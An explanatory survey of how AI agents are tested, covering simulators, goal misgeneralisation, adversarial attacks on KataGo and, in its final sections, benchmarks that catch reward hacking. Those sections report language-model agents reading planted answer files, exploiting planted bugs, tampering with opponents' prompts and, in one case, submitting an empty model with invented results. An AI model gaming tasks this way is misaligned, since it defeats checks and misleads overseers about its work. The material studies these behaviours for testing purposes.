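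The table gives the best result that any of the seven models achieved in each column, next to the repeated reference runs.

| What changed | Best order accuracy | Best gap error | Order accuracy, reference repeated | Gap error, reference repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5% | 0.459 | 100% | 0.005 |
| Orientation | 59.0% | 0.492 | 95% | 0.010 |
| Size | 75.8% | 0.500 | 100% | 0.020 |

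Order accuracy gives no credit for predicting no change, so a model can score worse than guessing without being systematically wrong about the direction. This could explain why some models scored near 30%.

A model may also do well on one kind of change and badly on another. Ctrl-World had the best order accuracy for size (75.8%) but only 35.9% for orientation. GE-Sim had the best order accuracy for orientation (59.0%) but only 42.4% for size.

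Across the seven models and 60 pairs, 400 of the 420 predictions (95.2%) understated how much the success rate changed. In one task, a policy's success rate in the reference simulator fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle was turned by 20 degrees. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models make policies look less sensitive to changes than they are. The 95.2% figure may overstate this problem, because the researchers chose the pairs at the reference simulator's boundaries. A world model with an equally sharp boundary a few centimetres away would show little change at the chosen pair and so count as understating the policy's sensitivity. A developer who relied on a model with either flaw could still deploy the robot in conditions where it fails.

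### Failures in only one driving simulator

Conventional simulators calculate movement with programmed rules, so objects don't appear from nowhere. But two simulators may give different results for the same test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) reports a test of a lane-keeping system on a 70-metre road with three curves. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator, Udacity, but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG.

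MultiSim uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for roads on which a simulated car fails. A failure counts as valid if it happens in all three simulators, and otherwise it is attributed to the simulator, much as testers of image classifiers discard failures on invalid pictures. MultiSim runs every candidate road in two of the simulators. It favours roads that differ from earlier ones, that make the car stray far from the centre of the lane in both simulators, and that give similar results in the two. A sample of the failures is then run five times in the third simulator, and the car must fail every time.

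Across three lane-keeping systems, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for an older method that searches in each simulator separately and then combines the results, and 47% for searches in a single simulator. The comparison slightly favours MultiSim, because failures from a single simulator had to recur in all five repeats in both other simulators to count as valid.

The choice of simulators mattered more than this average suggests. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for one driving system, but only about 25% for another. For the second system, the best pair was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% valid. A developer can't know in advance which pair will suit a new system.

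Running several simulators together mainly removes false failures. It doesn't always find more valid ones. For the first driving system, a search in Udacity alone found about as many as the best pair of simulators. Sorokin and colleagues had no results from real roads, so "valid" here means only that the three simulators agreed. Using several simulators can also discard real failures. If only one models a skid correctly, the car will skid only in that one, and the search will dismiss the failure as a simulator error. If all the simulators leave out the same thing, such as glare from a wet road, they will agree on a wrong result.

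### Combining a cheap simulator with a detailed one

Running every test in two detailed simulators takes a lot of computation. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) instead combines a detailed simulator with a less computationally demanding one that simplifies the car's movement and gives the driving system the exact location of everything. In an initial run of 592 scenarios in both, the two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

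Almost all of this agreement came from scenarios in which neither simulator reported a failure. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. When one reported a failure, the other confirmed it at most about a quarter of the time. The overall rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether the simulator that uses less compute can find failures.

*SimFusion* trains a classifier on these scenarios to predict where the simulators will agree. During the search for failures, a scenario runs in the simpler simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. The detailed simulator then checks every failure the simpler one finds.

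In the same amount of time, this method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as testing only in the detailed simulator, and used 31% fewer detailed runs. Preparing the classifier also took 7.4 hours of paired runs for one of the driving systems.

The mixture of simulators probably contributed more to this improvement than the classifier did. The full method found only 17% more failures than choosing the simulator at random for one driving system, and 22% more for the other. In the highway scenario, the full method averaged 44 failures per search, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator alone. A 22% advantage implies that random choice would find about 36, so it would account for most of the increase from 16 to 44.

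*SimFusion* also misses failures, because a scenario that passes in the less detailed simulator gets no second check. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of these scenarios in the detailed simulator, the car failed in 20% of those with a crossing pedestrian and 16% of those on the highway. Checking only the reported failures would not have revealed this. The researchers assumed the detailed simulator was right and, as in the ensemble study, ran no tests on a real road.

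### Simulators that give different results each time

A simulator may even give different results in identical runs, and software testers call a test flaky if its result changes in this way. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists several causes, including rounding in the physics calculations, parts of the program running in a different order, and delays in messages between those parts.

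Estimates of how often simulated driving tests are flaky vary widely. Valle and colleagues cite Amini and colleagues, who found that up to 74% of tests were flaky in some configurations. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of failure.

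Repeating each test is the obvious check, but it takes time. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each in CARLA. At that speed, running 100 scenarios ten times each would take about 217 hours on one machine.

The developer also has to decide how to treat failures that recur in only some repeats. MultiSim's rule is strict, since it requires a failure to recur in all five. A car that leaves its lane in 80% of runs on a given road has only a 33% chance of doing so in all five repeats, so the rule would usually discard a serious failure. Reporting the failure rate with its margin of error keeps this information.

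Variation may also come from the agent. Valle and colleagues studied three systems with different sources of randomness. An elevator controller used a randomised search to assign elevators, although its simulator was deterministic. A small wheeled robot varied mainly because of its simulator and software. A robot arm varied because its policy generates movements from random noise. The elevator controller and the arm would vary in real use too, so their failure rates are worth measuring. A developer can separate the two causes by recording the agent's actions in one run and replaying them several times. If the results still differ, the simulator is responsible.

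Flaky tests are also harder to diagnose. To find the cause of a failure, testers often use delta debugging, in which a program removes parts of the scenario and keeps each removal if the failure still occurs. If the simulator is flaky, the failure may disappear by chance, and a single run would then make the removed part look essential. Valle and colleagues therefore repeat the runs and compare the results statistically. Their shortened scenarios often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left out events that added randomness without contributing to the failure.

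### Where real trials are needed

Repeated runs and comparisons between simulators can expose an unreliable simulator, but they can't show that a simulator is accurate. Someone has to run the agent in the real environment to find out how often it succeeds there. This is easy when the real system is software, as in the Doom experiment, where Ha and Schmidhuber ran each agent 100 times in the original game. Developers can run only a small number of trials with robots and cars, so they have to choose them carefully.

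Testing in the real environment is most important for agents trained in the simulator, especially those with the highest simulated scores. A simulator error that rarely affects an ordinary policy may account for all of a trained agent's success.

Real trials are also worth running under conditions near a predicted boundary, where a few are enough to reveal large errors. In the invented cup example, the model predicted 75% success at the new position, but the true rate was 20%. Ten real trials would give about two successes. If the model were right, two or fewer successes would occur in only about one in 2,400 sets of ten trials. Small differences take far more trials to detect. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 85% of the time from one that succeeds 75% of the time takes about 250 trials of each.

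Both predicted failures and predicted successes need checking in real trials. Testing predicted failures shows how many are false, but only testing predicted successes can reveal failures the simulator missed. The Veo researchers tested both kinds when they compared success rates, but their safety trials covered only dangers the model had already shown, so those trials could not reveal how many it had missed. In the generated videos, a robot touched a person's hand as it reached for a block, and closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard. Both behaviours also occurred in real trials with props, so the predictions were useful warnings.

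Deliberately testing for missed dangers is hard, since a real trial could injure someone or damage the robot. Props reduce the risk, but a policy may react differently to a plastic hand than to a real one. Results from real trials also apply only to the version of the agent that the developer tested. If the agent keeps training in the simulator, it may find a fault that the earlier version had not found, so the developer will need to run new trials.

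## Checking that the tests include the cases where an agent fails

If the tasks leave out the situations in which an agent fails, its score can be misleading even when the tasks are solvable, the grader is correct and the simulator is accurate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top left corner in nearly every training maze. A mouse that learns to go to the corner therefore does almost as well in training as one that learns to go to the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the first mouse still finds its way to the corner but earns nothing.

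"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the proxy. This differs from specification gaming because the reward was correct in every maze.

### One level in a hundred

A maze with the cheese in the corner can't show whether the mouse has learned to seek the cheese or the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such a level non-distinguishing, and define it as one where every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. On a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than some amount C. The definition requires only one such policy because a mouse heading for the corner might still eat the cheese on the way, if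 the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes there.

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and a mouse that heads for the corner never gets the cheese on those levels but always gets it on the others. Later, someone uses the mouse in a set of mazes where 90% are distinguishing.

| What the mouse has learned | Score in training | Score in later use |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 |
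| Go to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 |

A tester who draws 100 random levels from the training generator has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including one that distinguishes a mouse seeking the cheese from a mouse heading for the corner. A 95% chance requires 299 levels. A sample of that size contains about three such levels on average, so the mouse heading for the corner would score about 99%, and the tester might well attribute its failures to chance. Testing it in one maze with the cheese in the opposite corner would be more informative than testing it on all 299 levels.

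### Average return and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about which training objectives allow this failure. Let V(π, Λ) be the average true return of policy π on a mix of levels Λ, and V\*(Λ) the highest average return any policy can achieve on that mix. A share α of the training levels is distinguishing, as is a larger share β of the levels used later.

One theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds a policy within ε of the best average. If α ≤ ε, some policy π pursues the proxy perfectly in later use and satisfies both

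V(π, training) ≥ V\*(training) − ε

V(π, later use) < V\*(later use) − βC

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. In later use it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. The theorem shows only that such a policy is good enough to count as a solution. Whether training produces it depends on which goal the agent learns more easily.

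The other theorem concerns training for the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return. If a policy π comes within ε of the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, then for any mix of levels in later use

V(π, later use) ≥ V\*(later use) − ε

The regret on any mix of levels can't be higher than the regret on the worst mix. A policy that can see the whole level could do the best thing on each level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero therefore loses at most ε on any mix. In the maze, if the mouse heads for the corner, a teacher that maximises regret would supply only mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

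The guarantee is less surprising than it looks, because the same ε is much harder to achieve for worst-case regret. A policy within 0.01 of the best average return may fail completely on 1% of levels, whereas one within 0.01 of the smallest worst-case regret can't lose more than 0.01 on any level. The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The agent sees the whole level. Otherwise the possible loss grows by the smallest worst-case regret that a single policy can achieve. In the T-shaped mazes described earlier, that was 1.0, enough to allow complete failure on ordinary mazes.
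- The teacher finds the worst mix of levels. If it finds only a nearly worst one, the bound weakens in proportion.
- The generator can produce the levels that will matter later.
- The reward is correct on distinguishing levels, although these are unusual cases in which designers may well have specified it badly.

The method's main attraction is that the designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal. A teacher that minimises the agent's return doesn't give the same protection.

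### Where regret-based training still failed

The experiments used three small grid worlds. The first was the maze with cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, so the proxy was to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth collecting, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels only.

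Agents trained on random levels pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, or about 1% in the world with the dish. Two regret-based methods, level replay and ACCEL, usually needed far fewer because they selected distinguishing levels more often than chance. When 1% of the levels in the corner maze were distinguishing, every version of both methods led to the intended behaviour. ACCEL succeeded in all three worlds even when 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing, but only if it received the true best return for each level from a program that solved the level.

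Regret-based training failed when distinguishing levels were so rare that the teacher seldom or never drew one. Level replay can get these levels only by drawing them, and in the main experiments ACCEL's alterations could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such alterations, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original generator produced no distinguishing levels.

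Inaccurate estimates of regret caused the other failure. In the world with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it estimated the best possible return from the agent's highest return so far. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance on a level with only three chests, so ACCEL underestimated regret on the most useful levels and treated them as unimportant. Mead and colleagues found a similar bias in their mazes with locked doors.

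Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability, but it could have the same weakness. A mouse that always goes to the corner never succeeds on most distinguishing levels, so those levels have a learnability of zero. Because the researchers built the proxies into their worlds, the experiments don't show how often agents learn a proxy that nobody planned.

### Robots on unfamiliar terrain

Changing the test can also change which training method looks best. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared fourteen curricula, or ways of choosing training terrain, for simulated four-legged robots. They trained each of five robots five times with each curriculum, for 350 runs in all. Eight parameters, such as slope, stair height and gap width, define a level. A robot succeeds if it never falls and ends at least a metre (adjusted for its size) from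 its starting point.

The researchers tested the robots on 2,048 random levels at a quarter of full difficulty, because most robots rarely managed the hardest ones. They also tested them on seven kinds of structured terrain that no curriculum had used in training, including staircases, trenches and waves. For three robots, the curriculum that did best on random levels was not the best on this held-out terrain. The table lists, for each of these robots, the best curriculum on random levels and then the best on held-out terrain.

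| Robot | Curriculum | Random levels | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | ACCEL, scored by learning progress | 64.0% | 40.4% |
| Go1 | Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Go2 | Terrain curriculum | 34.1% | 27.7% |
| Go2 | ACCEL | 27.8% | 33.4% |
| Barkour | Terrain curriculum | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Barkour | Level replay, scored by learnability | 31.1% | 45.2% |

The terrain curriculum, a common method in robotics, makes the ground harder when at least half of the robots on it succeed, and easier when they cover less than half the distance they should. Learning progress is the rise in an agent's return since it last tried the level.

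Some of these changes in which curriculum ranks first could be chance. With five runs each, the two leading curricula's scores do not differ significantly on Go1's random levels or on Barkour's held-out terrain. Curricula that scored about the same on random levels give clearer evidence. On Barkour's random levels, the version of ACCEL that scores levels by learning progress reached 59.0% and the terrain curriculum reached 60.1%, but on held-out terrain they reached 30.1% and 42.8%. The random levels probably favoured curricula that train on easy ground. One that drew random levels at a tenth of full difficulty was among the best on random levels for three robots, but never on held-out terrain.

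The held-out terrain is only moderately unfamiliar, since stairs, slopes and blocks also occur in training. Testing on terrain scanned outdoors might change the order again.

### Scoring the worst quarter

An average can hide a small group of levels on which an agent does badly, so Gilewicz and colleagues also report mean success on the worst quarter of levels. This measure, CVaR₂₅ (conditional value at risk), is easy to miscalculate.

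Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of success on every level and tries each one four times. By chance, it fails all four attempts on 6.25% of the levels and succeeds exactly once on 25%. The worst quarter then consists of the 6.25% with no successes and another 18.75% with one, so its average is

(0.0625 × 0 + 0.1875 × 0.25) / 0.25 ≈ 0.19

The true figure is 0.5, because no level is harder than any other. The error comes from using the same attempts to pick the levels and to score them, which favors levels where the agent was unlucky. Gilewicz and colleagues, like Rutherford and colleagues before them, avoid this by scoring the worst levels on separate attempts. They make two sets of four attempts at each level, use one set to pick the worst levels and the other to score them, then swap the sets and average the two results. In a simulation of 2,000 equally hard levels, this gave 0.49. When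 levels differ in difficulty, the corrected score will tend to be slightly too high, because four attempts rank the levels imperfectly and some of the hardest are not picked.

Worst-quarter scoring would barely expose the mouse in the first example. The mouse fails on 1% of levels, so its worst quarter is still mostly successes and it scores 0.96. The score also doesn't measure performance on levels missing from the test. On Barkour, level replay scored by learnability reached only 19.4% on the worst quarter of random levels, compared with 51.9% for the terrain curriculum, but it did at least as well as the curriculum on held-out terrain.

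### A blind spot in Go

A program that learns through self-play trains on positions from its own games, so it may seldom meet a position that it misjudges. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned this way and plays far better than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that was trained to beat KataGo and won 97% of its games against a 2022 version. Amateurs can easily beat this opponent.

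The cyclic attack gets the Go program KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring, and the opponent captures it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already begun the first, which was to start 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with such rings. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's convolutional network was causing the weakness.

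The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each defence. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
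| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training this attacker took 6% of the compute used to train the KataGo network it beat.

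The defences worked well against the attacks they were designed for. KataGo with the added positions never lost to the original attacker, and the version from the ninth and final round beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. A tester using only known attacks would have concluded that KataGo was safe. People find the new rings no harder to deal with than the old ones, but KataGo had evidently not learned a general rule about rings.

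Because changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. An opponent that shares KataGo's misjudgement won't exploit it, so nothing in training corrects the mistake. They did not test this by training a program with another method, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

More search gives some protection. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the cyclic attacker that won 65% against the December 2023 network won 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits. But the other results at 65,536 visits show that search alone is not enough.

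These win rates apply to networks from May 2024 or earlier, and later versions may resist the attacks better. KataGo also remains very strong in ordinary play. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a July 2026 match that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap. Observers had not expected him to win even with that advantage. In the deciding game Shin avoided fighting and secured territory, so the result isn't evidence that the cyclic attack still works.

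Training an attacker takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round defence, it took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing. It searches for a varied set of game situations in which a trained agent makes mistakes, without training an opponent, and it works with any type of agent.

### Repeated questions and close variants

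Small changes to an easy question can also expose failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 136 families of four questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. Eighteen language models answered each question six times.

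The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions correctly four times each. If it was right c_j times out of six on question j, its score for the family is

C(c₁,4)/C(6,4) × C(c₂,4)/C(6,4) × C(c₃,4)/C(6,4) × C(c₄,4)/C(6,4)

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from n. One wrong answer in the 24 attempts reduces the score from 1 to 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 possible choices avoid it.

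The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was correct on 97.8% of single attempts and scored 92.4% on families. Claude Opus 5.5 was correct on 91.2% of single attempts but scored only 63.0% on families. Much of this drop comes from requiring all 16 attempts to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 91.2% chance, all 16 would succeed only 23% of the time. The actual score is much higher because the failures are concentrated in certain questions.

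When one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who picked one question at random from such a family would miss the failure three times out of four. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. It accounted for 78 wrong attempts, compared with 11 for the other three questions together. The questions within a family may therefore be less equivalent than Kelly and colleagues intended, even though reviewers had checked them.

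In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model behaved like the mouse. It gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle whose key condition had changed, or accepted a false premise. Only the altered riddle can distinguish a model that reasons from one that remembers the answer. The 8% is approximate because another language model judged the answers.

The benchmark doesn't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong. It also has no human score for consistency, because people answered only the original question in each family. They were right 90.8% of the time.

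### Building a test that separates explanations

A tester can look for missing cases in four steps.

1. List the rival explanations of the agent's success. The mouse may be looking for cheese, going to the corner, or following a route it has memorised. Features that nearly all the training tasks share are a good place to start.

2. Build levels on which the explanations predict different results, and report the scores on them separately from the average. To separate the first two explanations, the tester moves the cheese. To test for a memorised route, the tester leaves the cheese in the corner and changes the walls. Each new level must be solvable, or failure on it proves nothing. If the agent passes 59 randomly generated levels of one kind without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 5% of levels of that kind.

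3. Change one factor at a time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and starting point of a maze fixed and put the cheese in 122 different places, which produced a map of where each mouse succeeded. Gilewicz and colleagues raised one terrain feature in six steps while leaving the rest of the ground flat, and recorded the largest value at which a robot still succeeded half the time. None of the curricula taught Go2 or Spot to cross even the smallest gap. Some failures need two factors together, such as a gap on a slope, so the tester should also try combinations. Learned world models are a poor place for these tests because they often misplace or blur the point of failure.

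4. Test on tasks from another source, such as a different generator, a newly trained attacker or problems written by people. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) includes a problem from a book in which Black must save a group, partly by letting White capture some stones and then capturing in return. A search program solved it, but a neural network misjudged positions in the problem and rated one of them 0.99 for White on a scale from −1 to 1. The pattern may have been too rare in the network's training data. Once a developer trains on such tasks, the tester needs new ones. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to its training, and Tseng and colleagues still trained another attacker that beat the May version.

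## Generating tests of misbehaviour

Developers also generate tasks to find out whether an agent will cheat or do harm when it has the chance. These tests can mislead too, since an agent may set off the detector without meaning to cheat, or may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested.

### Adding a loophole to a game

To measure how often an agent games its tasks, a person or a language model normally has to read the records of its attempts, and either can make mistakes. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this by planting the loopholes themselves. A program called a wrapper sits between the agent and an ordinary task. It passes the agent's usual actions on to the task and adds some new ones, such as opening files. For each planted loophole, the designer writes a function

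h(observation, action) = 1 if the action uses the loophole, and 0 otherwise

Every action goes through the wrapper, so the program can detect the use of a planted loophole without a judge.

Roth and colleagues wrapped 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and tested 12 language models on them. Each run was a series of three games and counted as a hack if the model used a loophole in any of them.

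| Loophole | What the model does | Games | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reads a file that contains the answer | 13 | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Logical bug | Exploits a fault planted in the game's code | 5 | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Opponent's prompt | Reads the opponent's private instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Opponent's input | Adds text to what the opponent sees | 8 | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

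The average rate across the four loopholes ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's average is a poor predictor of its rate on any single loophole. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs the least often but tampered with its opponent's input by far the most often. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 7 of 25 runs (28%). With so few runs, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

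The detector can establish with certainty what the model did, but not why. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the planted bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. A weak model may do this because it has lost track of the disks, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that many hacks are deliberate, because some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and because a model that hacked once usually did so again. Models repeated the hack so regularly in series of ten Wordle games that Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive". A simpler explanation for the repetition is that once a model has found the file, it doesn't have to look for it again.

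In tests of five of the models under varied conditions, hacking mostly became more common as the games got harder. Forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference.

### Planted solutions in command-line tasks

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the same method to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. A program copies each task's reference solution and tests into a folder named "admin" in the agent's container, and file watchers record every access. Five agents attempted each task once with each of five prompts. The table shows how often they opened a planted file.

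| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Do not access solutions or tests | Do not read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

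The first column is the hardest to interpret. The folder had a note identifying its contents as reference solutions and tests used to validate the benchmark, but no instruction for agents to stay out. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without it. The detector counted this as a hack, although the model had not broken any instructions or hidden what it did.

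The later columns are better evidence of misbehaviour because the agents had instructions that they could violate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to avoid unintended solutions. It considered whether copying a planted solution would be an exploit, and decided that it was "valid problem-solving". Its rate was higher with this warning than without one, but the difference could be chance. The wording of a prohibition also matters. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the scripts in the folder and reasoned that running them was allowed.

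Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but can't warn it about a loophole nobody has found. When agents given that prompt did hack, half of them first did so in the first quarter of the attempt. Many agents therefore probably came across the folder while looking around, before they had struggled with the task.

The watchers monitor only the planted files. An agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest, so the figures are a lower bound on gaming as a whole. They also can't be used to estimate how often a model would exploit a different loophole. Four of the models also took two other benchmarks. They cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating, but on at most 2% of the programming problems in EvilGenie. Of the four,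 GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

### Shortcuts left in the ordinary way

A careful model may avoid a planted folder of answers because it is too obvious, or the folder may be so obvious that using it seems permitted. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) copies common practice instead of planting anything. Grading scripts and data about the task often sit in the same workspace as the task. The benchmark's tasks include cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. A grader outside the workspace recalculates the answers, and separate rules check the record of the run for exploits, so a run can be graded correct and still be flagged for an exploit.

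In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. This takes about eight steps, but OpenAI's o3 noticed a file of the grader's data next to the log and copied the identifiers from it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the submission checker, saw that the checker never loaded the model, and submitted an empty file along with invented results.

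Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 had exploit rates between 0% and 13.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0%, which is consistent with true rates of up to 1.3%. On harder versions of the tasks, which had the same shortcuts but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly, the two models scored 1.8% and 1.2%, respectively, and R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. The increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance, but no model's rate fell, so a rate of 0% on easy tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on harder ones.

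R1-Zero's rate was also far above the 0.6% of DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training. R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while V3 was trained mainly to imitate examples. Thaman takes this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with hacking, but the two models' later training differed in other ways too.

Because Thaman did not choose the exploits in advance, the rule-based detector can miss them. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. With a sample that small, the detector could still be missing exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. It flagged 6.5% of all runs in the ordinary environment, so the true rate of exploits there could be almost twice as high.

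Randomising intermediate results, restricting access to files and protecting the grader reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed. The exploit rate therefore depends on the environment as well as the model.

### Grid worlds with a hidden score

A designer can also deliberately build a fault into the reward, as in the grid worlds described at the start, which have a visible score and a hidden one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced these worlds, acknowledges that judging an agent by a hidden score can seem unfair.

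The unfairness matters more for language models, which could follow the designer's aim if told what it was. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* presents these worlds as text. The prompt gives the grid and the available actions but no goal, so that models can't simply recite safe behaviour. In the Boat Race world, an agent should complete laps but can also collect reward by stepping on and off a single arrow. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.1 there, which rose to 22.0 when the experimenters told it to complete laps. A related reasoning model reached 48.4 without being told. The experimenters conclude that the missing goal is not the main problem, but supplying it closed 54% of the gap between the two models.

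In the Absent Supervisor world, a short route crosses a tile where a supervisor, if present, punishes the agent. All four large models did much better on the visible score than on the hidden one, but they took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. They may not have known that the tile was forbidden, so these results are poor evidence that they would behave worse when nobody is watching.

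The training experiments are more convincing because they compare the same models before and after training. Small Qwen models began near the bottom on both scores. After reinforcement learning in Boat Race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, where completing laps would have earned about 50. The training must have produced this gap between the two scores. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not prevent the same kind of failure in Absent Supervisor.

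### Scenarios written by language models

Checking whether a model opened a file can't always detect misbehaviour such as lying to a user or helping with fraud, so researchers have language models write the tests. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., Anthropic, 2022) describes 154 sets of questions generated this way, on subjects such as flattery and the wish to avoid being shut down. Crowdworkers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Their agreement shows that the questions make sense, but not that a model would act the way its answers suggest.

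Anthropic's later tool Petri (2025) tests behaviour in longer interactions. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model calls, and a judge model scores the conversation for qualities such as deception. The auditor makes up everything the tested model sees as the conversation goes on, so one implausible email or file can reveal that the situation is a test. A later version therefore uses a classifier to spot unrealistic messages.

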